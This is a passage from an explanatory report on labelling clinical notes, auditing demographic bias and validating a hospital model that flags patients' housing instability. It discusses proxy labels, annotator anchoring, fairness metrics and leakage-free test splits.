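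The housing annotators only choose a label, so they leave fewer clues of this kind. But the team can create similar clues when it selects the notes. If it finds positive examples by searching for "homeless", the model can learn to spot that word and still score well on other notes found the same way. Di Cara raises this problem with Twitter datasets, where papers did not make clear whether researchers had removed their search terms before training. The hospital can check for this problem by masking the search words in its test notes and scoring the model again.

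### When a label stands in for something else

Hospitals already hold millions of labels as diagnosis codes, and using them is much cheaper than paying annotators. A code is a proxy label, a recorded fact that developers use in place of what they want to detect. *Social determinants of health associated with newly documented opioid‐related postpartum readmissions* (2026) uses codes for housing and other social needs, and notes that they show a need was documented but do not directly measure someone's circumstances.

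The difference between codes and notes is large for housing. Ralevski and colleagues found 182 patients whose notes showed current or past housing instability, but only 33 had a code for it. A model trained on the codes would have treated the other 149 as examples of people without a housing problem. Another 11 patients had the code even though their notes showed stable housing, possibly because staff had entered it years earlier.

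Billing may be part of the reason. *Supporting Emergency Department Patients Experiencing Homelessness* (2025) explains that US emergency departments typically can't bill for homelessness as a primary diagnosis, but adding the code can support a higher payment for the visit. If staff enter codes mainly when they have a financial reason to, a model trained on the codes will partly learn the hospital's billing practices.

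Online posts are a weaker stand-in. *Disordering Datasets* (Mathur, Lustig and Kaziunas, 2022) is a close reading of three datasets from a competition to detect mental illness in text.

One dataset contains essays that British schoolchildren wrote in the 1960s about the lives they imagined at 25. The labels are their teachers' scores for the children's behaviour, with a higher score meaning more signs of a problem. A child who wanted to join the navy scored 4, while one who wanted to be a hospital matron and kept fish scored 57. Nothing in the essays obviously explains the gap. Mathur and colleagues warn that teachers' views of poorer children may have affected the scores, in which case a model would learn to predict those views.

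In another dataset, experts graded Reddit posts for suicide risk. Many of the people posting already knew they were at risk and described trying and failing to get help. The grades may reflect the danger expressed in the posts fairly well, but identifying these people was not the main obstacle to their care.

For the Twitter dataset, researchers labelled people as having depression or post-traumatic stress disorder if they said so in a tweet and an annotator judged that they weren't joking. Software then estimated each person's age and gender. It estimated that one user was about 34, although his tweets described serving in Vietnam.

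Mathur and colleagues interpret three datasets, so they don't measure how much such labels reduce accuracy, but a study that Di Cara cites did. Its models were trained on data from people who had mentioned schizophrenia or followed related accounts. They did fairly well on similar data but poorly on patients whom clinicians had diagnosed. Overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training data, may also have contributed to the poor results.

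Few researchers in this field check their labels against anything outside the posts. Di Cara found such a check in only 16 of 119 datasets, while 68 had neither a check nor any clinical input. In the 2026 review of mental health prediction, only 8.5% of studies reported that trained clinicians had supplied the labels. Even with a validated questionnaire, researchers must choose a cutoff. Di Cara found that some counted people as depressed if they scored above 22 on a standard scale, while others required more than 30, so someone who scored 25 would be labelled depressed in one dataset and healthy in another.

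### Language models as annotators

Language models can now label notes far more cheaply than people can. *Reducing Annotation Costs Using Knowledge Distillation for Label‑Efficient Negation Detection* (2026) estimates that labelling 4,200 radiology reports would take 63 to 126 hours by hand, compared with about $76 and 6 to 12 hours of work on the prompt using GPT-5.3. But the task was easy. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.957) on whether a report ruled out a finding.

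Results are less consistent when the task needs more judgement. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) had 46 models label 380 notes for 29 conditions. The best reached an F1 score of about 72% overall. GPT and Claude models scored about 93% for high blood pressure but only about 77% for drug abuse. The study used old models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current models may well do better.

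The labels used to score the models had weaknesses too. A medical student labelled the notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology resident labelled those from the other. A senior radiologist supervised them and made spot checks, but no note was labelled twice. When a model correctly found a condition that the student had missed, the test counted it as an error. Some of the shortfall from 100% therefore comes from labelling errors, which better models won't fix.

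Human annotators miss relevant information. Ralevski and colleagues report that their annotators found 70% of notes showing housing instability while GPT-4 found 92%, though the annotators raised fewer false alarms. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026) offers a likely reason: a lone reviewer with many notes to read may stop at the first plausible answer or overlook a mention.

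However, Ralevski and colleagues' comparison favours GPT-4. Before settling on the final labels, they checked the human labels against GPT-4's output to find notes that people had missed. The annotators also read only notes that at least one of four automated methods had flagged, so a patient's housing problem that all four missed wasn't counted as an error for any of them.

### When people check a model's suggestions

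Many teams combine the two approaches by having a model suggest labels and a person correct them. Gallifant and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 17 research staff labelled some notes with suggestions and some without. Suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242. Accuracy clearly improved, from 84% to 93%, in labelling whether the clinician blamed the cancer drug for the side effect. For the severity of current side effects, it rose from 76% to 81%, a difference that could easily be chance.

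Agreement on severity rose much more. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that works for more than two annotators, went from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. The likely explanation is anchoring, in which people stay close to the first answer they see. Gallifant and colleagues warn that reviewers may accept a model's mistakes this way. A team that reported only the higher agreement would mislead readers about how much its labels had improved.

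*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows how anchoring can distort a model's evaluation. In the study, 410 online workers labelled excerpts from community conversations about topics such as vaccination and housing costs. Workers who saw a model's suggestions were no faster, though they also had to answer an extra question about them. They felt more confident, and their labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to score the model, its measured performance rose significantly. Workers who saw suggestions did not fail basic comprehension checks significantly more often, so they don't seem to have stopped paying attention.

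*Digital Registrar* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Two pathologists corrected a model's draft labels for cancer reports, then labelled 196 of the cases again without the draft. Their agreement with each other hardly changed. They may have remembered some cases, and the comparison doesn't directly show whether the draft had influenced either of them. Still, it suggests that specialists reading fairly explicit reports are less easily swayed. Housing notes are often vague, so the hospital should probably expect results closer to those of Schroeder and colleagues.

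A model that labels notes can also share mistakes with the model under test. If the hospital uses one language model to label both its training notes and its test notes, the test will not reveal that model's labelling mistakes. The same problem arises if the same people label both sets. Using another vendor's model may help, but different models can misread the same phrase. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge this problem with models that judge other models' output.

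Even labels that people have reviewed several times can contain undetected errors. *Large language models can extract metadata for annotation of human neuroimaging publications* (2025) compared human and model annotation of research papers rather than clinical notes. Graduate students were 94.2% accurate, a language model 95.6%, and several rounds of human review 99.6%. But the study found the remaining errors in the reviewed labels by checking where the model disagreed, so it would have missed any error the model also made.

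The safest arrangement is to let a model help label the training notes and have people label the test notes without seeing its suggestions. *Extraction of Pain Severity and Functional Interference From Clinical Narratives* (2026), a study plan, adds the sensible step of comparing two language models' labels with experts' labels on 600 notes before using a model to label notes on a large scale.

If people can check only some of a model's labels, they should include notes that it didn't flag. Suppose a model labels 5,000 notes and flags 500 as showing a housing need, and reviewers confirm 450 of them, so 90% of the flags are correct. If 2% of the other 4,500 notes also show a housing need, the model has missed 90 cases and found only 83% of the total. Reviewers who check only the flagged notes would not discover the missed cases. A random sample of 200 unflagged notes would turn up about four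 of them, enough to reveal the problem but too few to measure it precisely.

### Looking after the annotators

*Large Language Models Using Clinical Text in Pediatrics* (2026) reviewed studies of children's records and found 33 that tested models against human labels. Clinicians supplied the labels in 22 of them and trained non-experts, such as medical students, in 10. The labelers in the remaining study were not reported. The right expertise depends on what is being labeled. A social worker may judge a note about housing better than a surgeon would. The San Francisco team's annotators lacked the experience to judge violence between partners or relatives.

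Labelling also takes longer than managers may expect. Having two people each label the same 5,000 notes would take almost 1,200 hours in total at the 428 seconds per note that Gallifant and colleagues measured without suggestions. A yes-or-no housing label should be quicker, but the hospital still has to schedule staff time for it. Schroeder and colleagues advised online workers to spend 20 to 30 minutes on their task, but they took 35 on average. If an employer sets a flat fee for 25 minutes of work and the job takes 35, the hourly rate falls by more than a quarter. Paying per note also encourages rushing, which makes careless labels more likely. The hospital can avoid both problems by timing the pilot and paying by the hour.

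Some of the text is distressing. The Reddit posts that Mathur and colleagues describe include accounts of suicide attempts, and notes about housing may describe violence or the loss of children. The hospital should warn annotators before they agree to the work, limit how long they read such notes at a stretch, let them skip a note without giving a reason, and offer them someone to talk to. These steps are based more on an employer's duty to its staff than on experiments. The hospital will have to ask the annotators whether the steps are enough, since figures for speed and agreement won't show this. It should ask again if a model takes over the first pass, because people who check only the flagged notes may read fewer notes overall but a higher proportion of upsetting ones.

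## Do models pick up prejudice from clinical notes, and do the proposed corrections work?

Even with careful labels, the housing model may work better for some patients than for others. Clinicians may write differently about different groups, and the notes may include too few examples from some groups for the model to learn from. A general language model has also learned associations from the other text it was trained on. A hospital that finds a gap in performance has to identify the causes, because fixing one can leave the others in place.

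### How clinicians write about patients

Stigmatising language is wording that blames or labels patients, or casts doubt on what they report. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation* (Barcelona, Scharp and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine studies published by April 2022. In one study of 9,521 notes from a US medical centre, notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of presenting the patient's account as hearsay, as in "she claims the pain is worse". Another, of 48,651 hospital admission notes, found stigmatising words in 6.9% of notes for patients with diabetes, 3.4% for those with substance use disorders and 0.7% for those with chronic pain. In a survey of 22,959 patients, about one in ten had felt judged or offended by something in their outpatient notes.

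Estimates of how common stigmatising language is depend heavily on the definition. The search of 13 million notes, which covered only wording that expresses doubt about the patient, found it in under 1%. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* cites a large study that used a different approach and found stigmatising language in 42.8% to 59.1% of notes, depending on the type of note. Simple word searches can also miscount, since "abuse" can refer to a patient's drug use or to violence the patient suffered.

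*Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* provides the evidence most relevant to the housing model. It covers 93,107 notes from the largest municipal safety-net system in the United States and reports the highest rates of stigmatizing language for patients with several illnesses, substance use problems or a record of homelessness. The language was concentrated in acute notes by social workers, counsellors and psychologists. These notes are probably among the most informative about housing, so the hospital can't simply leave them out.

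This wording can influence the next reader. *Words Matter* cites experiments in which clinicians who read a case containing stigmatising language had more negative attitudes towards the patient. Such language may also influence models. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, describe an earlier audit of emergency triage in which stigmatising wording pushed models towards less aggressive treatment. A model that drafts the next note could also repeat the wording, a risk that *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* raises for AI-written summaries.

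### Inferring race from a note that doesn't mention it

Models can infer a patient's race from clinical notes even after explicit mentions of it are removed. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed these mentions from nursing notes at hospitals in Boston and New York, then trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or white. The best models scored an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. When 42 doctors tried the same task on ten of the Boston notes, they were right 54% of the time.

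Some of the clues to a patient's race were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients, but others are harder to justify. Words for bruising and redness predicted that a patient was white, possibly because nurses missed these signs on darker skin. In the Boston data, notes mentioned a husband for 64% of married white women and 50% of married Black women. "Very difficult" appeared somewhat more often in notes about Black patients. In one example, adding a sentence that called a family "loving and caring" changed a model's prediction from Black to white.

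A model that can infer race doesn't necessarily use it to anyone's disadvantage. To test whether one could, Adam and colleagues took real notes from 2,014 Black and 2,014 white patients and invented treatment decisions that favoured white patients. A model trained on those decisions, without access to patients' race, reproduced part of the bias. A 10-point gap in the training data led to a gap of about 3 points in the model's recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to one of nearly 10 points. Because the decisions were artificial, these figures don't estimate the bias in any real system, but the experiment shows that a hospital can't rule out racial bias by withholding patients' race from its model.

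The doctors' poor guesses are a problem for human review. A social worker who checks the housing model's flags one by one probably won't notice if the model is using the word "difficult" as a sign of race.

### Too few examples, and habits learned elsewhere

Under-representation can cause a gap even if clinicians write about everyone in the same way. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicted acute kidney injury from the records of 703,782 adults. Women made up 6.38% of the patients in its training data, and it performed worse for them, though it didn't depend on stigmatising prose. The housing model will likewise have few examples from patients who rarely get past the emergency department.

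General language models can introduce biases of their own. Chen and colleagues also report that models trained on scientific articles completed templates of clinical notes by recommending "hospitals" for violent white patients and "prison" for violent Black patients. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, prompted GPT-4 for 1,000 descriptions of a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, and the patient was Black in 966 of them. Black people are at higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the difference. A hospital that used such a model to write synthetic training notes would add the exaggeration to its own data.

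### Changing only the patient's identity

In an identity-swap audit, researchers give a model the same case several times, change only the patient's stated race, sex or circumstances, and compare the answers. Zack and colleagues did this with 19 teaching cases. GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging, such as CT or MRI, 9% less often for Black patients than for white patients. In a separate heart case, it rated a stress test as highly important in 58% of answers about a woman and 71% of answers about a man. Changing race or sex significantly affected how it ranked the correct diagnosis in seven of the 19 cases, but no group consistently had the worst rankings. On one question, it was more inclined to judge pain as exaggerated in white men than in Black, Hispanic or Asian patients.

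Later audits were much larger. Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, gave nine models 500 synthetic emergency cases, each labelled with one of 23 patient identities or none. Differences in triage were small. Averaged across the models, labelling a patient Black or unhoused raised the share of cases rated urgent by less than two percentage points. The effects on mental health recommendations were much larger, with GPT-4o 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment if the patient was labelled unhoused.

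The published version, from 2025, used 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers, according to UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias, Potential for Misdiagnosis*. Models recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups, according to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found no improvement on GPT-4o.

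The 2026 audits disagree more than the earlier ones. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* (McCalla, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten mostly older models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The models almost always diagnosed anorexia in clear cases, whoever the patient was. In ambiguous cases with identical symptoms, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients. McCalla and colleagues describe Black patients as over six times more likely than white patients to get this diagnosis, but 6.09 is an odds ratio, and the rate was 2.5 times as high.

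Neither diagnosis was clearly right for the ambiguous cases, so the study measures inconsistency rather than error. The models never diagnosed depression in a white woman in 720 attempts, although they must have diagnosed it in about half of the white men. That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Young and Matthews found almost no differences by race or sex in how models responded to pain cases. In November 2026, they ran 17 models, some under several settings, on 56 cases that stated the patient's race and sex directly or implied them only through names. None of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 comparisons showed differences in rated pain equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. They are less certain about opioids, because their first experiment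 could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. Most of the commercial models were small and cheap, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. Models gave the same white man the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of answers, depending on the model and its settings. A hospital that checked only for racial bias would miss this variation.

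The kind of decision may explain part of the disagreement between audits. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* audited OpenEvidence, which tens of thousands of US doctors use daily. It found that the tool's advice on triage, tests and treatment was consistent across sociodemographic groups, but its advice on mental health screening differed sharply. Models seem to rely more on identity when the rules leave room for interpretation. Pain doesn't fit this pattern, which would predict more reliance on identity because doctors have no objective test for pain. One guess is that developers trained their models to be careful about the well-known disparity in pain treatment.

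Statistical significance can also make a tiny effect look important. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* reports 25,380 assessments of dental X-rays by GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Identity labels changed some recommendations in all three models, but the largest effect on any graded scale was less than 6% of the distance between adjacent categories.

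### What an identity swap can't test

These audits are good at isolating the effect of a label, because if only the label changes and the average answer shifts, the label caused the shift. But a model may also change its answer when researchers run the same prompt again. Young and Matthews cite a study in which one clinical system did so in 8.7% of repeated pairs, and in 17.9% of those about caution with controlled drugs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that adding a demographic description changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers to medical exam questions, but some of those answers would probably have changed without it.

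The direction of a change in triage level also matters. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) tests models on children's emergency cases and separates undertriage, which can delay urgent treatment, from overtriage, which uses staff and beds that another child may need.

Some changes are also reasonable. In the test of 500 emergency cases, several models recommended admission more often for unhoused patients. A doctor might do the same for someone with pneumonia who has no home to recover in.

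The main limitation of an identity swap is that it keeps the rest of the note the same. Real notes may also differ because clinicians asked one patient about housing and not another, or recorded one patient's story in more detail. The housing model could therefore give identical answers to every swapped note and still miss more Black patients, because their real notes contain less of the information it needs. Identity swaps test only how the model responds to a label, so the hospital also has to compare error rates between groups of its own patients. Even then, it won't know whether staff act on the flags equally for each group.

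The hospital should include more than race and sex in both tests. Young and Matthews describe a triage audit, based on patient outcomes, in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Anadria, Giachanou and colleagues (2024) found in *Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Natural Language Processing* that most studies examine gender, race and, less often, age, and that people with disabilities or psychiatric diagnoses get little attention.

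### Equal by which measure?

A model with a good overall score can still perform much worse for a smaller group. Suppose 1,000 patients have a housing need and the model finds 900 of them, a sensitivity of 90%. If 900 of the 1,000 belong to one group and the model finds 828 of those (92%), it has found only 72 of the 100 in the other group (72%). Patients in the smaller group are then 3.5 times as likely to be missed. Because that group has only 100 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 80%.

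Researchers can define fairness between groups in several ways, including:

- Equal sensitivity: the model finds the same share of patients who have a need in every group.
- Equal predictive value: when the model flags a patient, it is right equally often in every group.
- Calibration by group: if the model gives patients a 30% chance of having a need, about 30% of them have one in every group.

A model can satisfy two of these and badly fail the third. In the invented example below, the model estimates each patient's chance of having a housing need as either 50% or 10%, and the hospital flags every patient with a 50% estimate.

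| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Given a 50% chance (flagged) | 250 | 50 |
| Given a 10% chance (not flagged) | 750 | 950 |
| Have a housing need | 200 | 120 |
| Have a need and get a flag | 125 | 25 |
| Predictive value | 50% | 50% |
| Sensitivity | 62.5% | 21% |

The model's scores are perfectly calibrated in both groups, and half the patients it flags in each group have a need. But it finds 62.5% of the patients with a need in group A and only 21% in group B, where fewer patients have notes that strongly suggest a need.

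Equalising the error rates creates a different problem. Let s be sensitivity, f the share of patients without a need whom the model wrongly flags, and p the prevalence, or share of the group with a need. Then

predictive value = s × p ÷ (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a model flags 80% of people who have a need and 10% of people who don't, and these rates are the same in two groups. If 20% of the first group has a need, 67% of the flags in that group are right. If 5% of the second group has one, 30% of the flags there are right. When prevalence differs between groups, equal error rates will make the share of correct flags differ too, unless the model raises no false alarms.

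The hospital should therefore choose based on the harm each kind of mistake does. An unnecessary visit from a social worker takes about half an hour, while a missed patient may go back to sleeping in a car, so sensitivity by group should come first. Predictive value still matters, because staff may stop trusting a group's flags if most of them are wrong. Calibration also matters if staff see the scores themselves.

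### Do the corrections work?

The earliest possible correction is to audit the notes before training. Davenport, Sirrianni and Chisolm (2024), in *Machine learning data sources in pediatric sleep research*, searched notes on 44,244 children for 178 words and phrases about sleep. A model could predict a child's race or ethnicity from those terms alone, with an average AUC of 0.72. The odds of a child's notes containing a term about poor sleep quality were 41% lower for Black children and 48% lower for Hispanic children than for white children. White children's notes tended to name specific sleep problems, while other children's notes more often described daytime effects such as irritability.

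This was a useful warning for anyone planning to train a sleep-problem detector on those notes. But Davenport and colleagues used notes from one hospital's primary care network, trained no detector and tested no correction, so the study doesn't show that an audit makes a model fairer. It also can't separate differences in children's sleep from differences in what doctors asked or wrote. For the housing model, the hospital could run a similar search and then ask a sample of patients about their housing, which would help separate differences in housing from differences in what doctors asked or wrote.

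Removing revealing words has a limited effect. When Adam and colleagues deleted the 25 words most predictive of each race from the Boston notes, the AUC for predicting race fell from 0.83 to 0.73, so the model could still tell the groups apart fairly well. They report this test only for Boston, but removing explicit mentions of race had failed to hide it at both hospitals.

Deleting words also removes medical information. Anadria and colleagues describe a study that removed the most gendered words from clinical notes, including "he" and "she" but also "prostate", "hysterectomy" and "osteoporosis". In housing notes, a word such as "shelter" might be both associated with race and the best evidence that someone needs help.

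Changing how staff write would preserve more of the content. The safety-net system is piloting neutral terms in its templates, such as "substance misuse" instead of "substance abuse". *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* describes a planned system, ENGAGE, that would detect stigmatising wording in home-care notes and suggest alternatives. Both approaches may make notes more respectful, which is worth doing anyway, but they are unlikely to remove a bias that comes from what staff leave out.

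Rebalancing gives smaller groups more weight in training, or includes equal numbers from each group. It is a sensible response to under-representation, but it can't correct biased decisions in the data. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, which used equal numbers of Black and white patients, the model still learned to favour white patients because the treatment decisions in the data favoured them. Training a model on balanced data first may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues cite work in which this did not prevent problems when developers later trained the model on unbalanced data. McCalla and colleagues cite a review in which most attempts to reduce racial bias in clinical AI adjusted the data in ways like these without checking the effect on care.

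Training constraints act on the model directly. Developers can add a penalty whenever error rates differ between groups. They can also train a second model to guess race from the first model's internal representation of a note, and penalise the first whenever the guess is right. Adam and colleagues cite earlier work in which this second method had difficulty removing bias from models of clinical text. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reaches the more hopeful conclusion that debiasing algorithms "showed promise", but this does not show that a method will work on a particular hospital's notes. All 24 studies that Anadria and colleagues reviewed were set in US hospitals, and most did not explain their choice of methods. A constraint can also close a gap by making the model worse for the group it served better, so hospitals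 should compare each group's results before and after adding one.

Changing the prompt is the easiest correction for a general language model. UCSF reports that prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o, but the result covers only that model and only vignettes. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to avoid bias while inventing patients, it overcorrected and produced too many women and Black patients for every disease. Telling it to consider how common each disease was in each group made little difference. If the hospital adds an instruction about fairness to the housing prompt, it should rerun the whole test by group, and again after changing models.

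The last option is to set a separate cut-off for each group. In the earlier example, the hospital could lower the cut-off for the smaller group until sensitivity rose from 72% to 90%, which would find 18 more of that group's 100 patients with a need. If this also added 90 false alarms, social workers would make five unnecessary visits for each extra patient found. These numbers are invented. Another hospital would need to test the cut-off again because its different notes would produce different scores.

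Group thresholds also raise an ethical objection. Two patients with identical notes could get different answers because of their race, and the software would need each patient's race to apply the right threshold. For a service as low-risk as a social worker's visit, lowering the threshold for everyone may be better. This would take more staff time, but the software would not use anyone's race.

### Guessing a patient's race to test for bias

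Records often lack the group labels needed for these comparisons, but researchers can estimate them. One common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines a person's surname with the racial make-up of the area where they live. Other methods search the notes for clues to a patient's group.

Anadria and colleagues support estimating patients' race when it isn't recorded, because a hospital can't measure or correct a gap between groups it can't identify. They want similar tools for countries other than the United States. The work on nursing notes strengthens their case. If a model can infer race from the text, it can still use race when the hospital refuses to estimate it, but the hospital can't check for gaps between groups.

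However, patients may have withheld the information on purpose, as Bear Don't Walk and colleagues warned about sexual orientation. A wrong guess could also stay in a patient's record. Estimates are least reliable for some of the people who matter most here. For example, a method that depends on addresses will work badly for patients who don't have one.

Errors in the estimated group labels can hide the gap the hospital is looking for. For the two groups with sensitivities of 92% and 72%, the true gap is 20 points. If the method puts 20% of the smaller group and 5% of the larger one in the wrong group, and those mistakes are unrelated to the model's own errors, the measured sensitivities will be about 92% and 79%, and the gap will appear to be about 12 points. A small gap measured with guessed labels is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

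The hospital should first ask patients to volunteer their race or ethnicity and explain that it will use the answers to check for unequal treatment. If too many answers are missing, it can estimate race for the test only, let only the testers see the estimates, and delete them afterwards. It can check the estimation method against patients who did answer, though they may differ from those who didn't. Estimating is much harder to justify for sexual orientation or immigration status, where exposure could do serious harm. For these, the hospital should rely on volunteers and identity-swap tests, though it will learn less this way.

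## What should validation show before a system is used?

In the team's own test, the housing model may find 90% of patients with a need, but it may find far fewer once the hospital starts using it. Developers can look for the causes of such a gap one at a time by testing the model in conditions increasingly close to real use.

### Five tests, in order

| Test | What the team does | Mistake it can catch |
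|---|---|---|
| Internal validation | Scores the model on held-out patients from the same source as the training data | The model has memorised its examples and fails on new patients |
| Temporal validation | Scores it on notes written after the training notes | Templates, wording or patients have changed |
| External validation | Scores it on another hospital's notes | The model relies on one hospital's habits |
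| Silent trial | Runs it on live patients' data and withholds the output from their care team | Notes arrive late or incomplete, or the model raises too many flags |
| Controlled trial | Compares care with and without the model | The flags are right but don't help anyone |

The first three tests use old records, so wrong flags can't affect anyone's care. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends locking the model (making no further changes) for the silent trial, and only then testing whether its output improves care. If a disappointing result leads the team to adjust the model, the team needs new patients for the next test, because results from the earlier patients influenced the changes.

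Few systems reach the last test, an evaluation of clinical effectiveness. HealthDay (2026) reported that researchers found such evaluations for only three of the 1,357 AI medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised.

### Why the same model can be right 69% or 16% of the time

Predictive value varies with prevalence between hospitals, just as it does between groups of patients. Suppose the housing model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity (it correctly rules out a housing need in 90% of patients who don't have one), and two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients.

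| | Hospital where 20% have a need | Hospital where 2% have a need |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a need | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| False flags | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flags that are right | 69% | 16% |

At the second hospital, social workers would make more than five wasted visits for every useful one. The model would need a specificity of about 98%, with the same sensitivity, for half of its flags there to be correct.

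Published results can hide this problem because developers often add extra positive cases to their test sets to have enough to study. *Development and assessment of a natural language processing model* (Hatef, Rouhizadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes software that finds homelessness and insecure housing in the notes of three US health systems. At Johns Hopkins, 3.8% of the patients who had answered a housing questionnaire reported a problem, but the team built its dataset from equal numbers of patients with and without one. With that even mix, 90% of the invented model's flags would be right, compared with only 26% if 3.8% of patients had a need. A hospital should therefore recalculate the share of correct flags a vendor reports, using the rate of need among its own patients.

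### Keeping each patient on one side of the split

Most patients have several notes. If the team sets aside a random fifth of all notes for testing, many patients will have notes in both the training and test sets, and the model can score well by recognising those patients. For example, if one homeless man's notes often mention his dog, Biscuit, the model could learn to associate the name with homelessness and use it to classify his test notes correctly. Researchers call this leakage. Copied text makes it worse, because a test note may repeat whole paragraphs from a training note.

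Ganesan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *From Word Sequences to Behavioral Sequences*, measured the effect using daily video diaries from people with symptoms of post-traumatic stress. In one experiment with transcripts from 20 people, they trained a model to predict how severe each person's symptoms were that day, on a scale from 1 to 5. They split the diaries in three different ways and compared the model's average error with the error from always guessing the training average.

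| Test diaries | Model's error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| From people the model had never seen | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| From later days, same people | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The random split made the model look useful, but the model did worse than a constant guess on new people. Twenty people is a very small group to learn from. In later experiments with more of the study's 238 participants, the models beat the average on new people too.

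In those experiments, Ganesan and colleagues tested a model on later days from people in its training data. Its predictions of each person's average severity correlated almost perfectly with the truth (0.96), but its predictions of day-to-day changes correlated only weakly (0.30). A housing model might similarly learn which patients have been homeless before but fail to detect that someone lost their flat last week. The hospital can check for this by scoring the model separately on patients whose housing has recently changed.

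Leakage inflates a score more when a patient's records are more alike and when more patients appear in both the training and test sets. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites a study of brain scans in which splitting by image slice instead of by person inflated accuracy by 29% to 55%. Neighbouring slices are nearly identical, so leakage will usually inflate scores less for clinical notes, which vary more. In *Using Natural Language Processing to Identify Adverse Drug Events*, 18 of 217 test notes came from patients who also had notes in the training set. Removing those 18 did not lower the F1 score of any of the nine models, but they were only 8% of the test notes, so recognising patients could not have raised the scores much.

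Splitting the training and test data by patient takes one extra line of code, so a team has no good reason to skip it. The team should also check whether the notes contain the answers the system is meant to predict. Clinicians sometimes paste a completed questionnaire into a note, and at Johns Hopkins, Hatef and colleagues removed that text because the questionnaire was their reference standard.

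Even a clean split between training and test data tests a model only on the kind of patients it learned from. The review *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* found that studies generally split their data at random. Only three tested on data from a different period or a somewhat different group of patients. The median test set had 300 documents, which is too few to judge much about how a model performs on a rare condition.

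### What happens when a system moves

Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both of the next two tests in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*. Their system reads the short notes that nurses write when patients arrive at an emergency department. They trained it on notes from a Melbourne hospital from 2012 to 2017, then tested it on 329,655 notes from the next four years and 316,877 from a regional hospital 150 km away. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how well a system balances false alarms against missed cases across all cut-offs (1 is perfect).

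The system scored 0.84 in both internal validation and on the later notes, but 0.78 at the regional hospital. Patients at the two hospitals were similar in age and sex, the annotators used the same definitions, and the system's spelling correction worked equally well at both. But the regional notes were about twice as long, and self-harm there more often involved swallowing medication. A score of 0.78 may be good enough to follow trends across a state, which is one of the system's purposes. Rozova and colleagues say decisions about individual patients would require near-perfect performance.

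Some tasks transfer to a new hospital better than others. *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts* reports on moving software for epilepsy notes from the University of Pennsylvania to the University of Michigan. The software's agreement with human annotators on whether a patient was free of seizures fell by 0.12. Agreement hardly changed (0.88 and 0.87) when the task was to find the text that gave the date of the last seizure. Copying out a phrase probably depends less on a hospital's writing style than judging what a whole note means does.

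A model may also lose little accuracy when it moves between hospitals in one organisation. A model that reads cardiac surgery notes did about as well at other hospitals in the same health system, according to *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*. In *Multicenter Validation of Natural Language Processing Algorithms*, rules that the Mayo Clinic had written for hip replacement notes worked well at two other centres, and better after local changes. Surgeons' notes on a standard operation contain similar information everywhere, whereas notes about housing vary more between sites.

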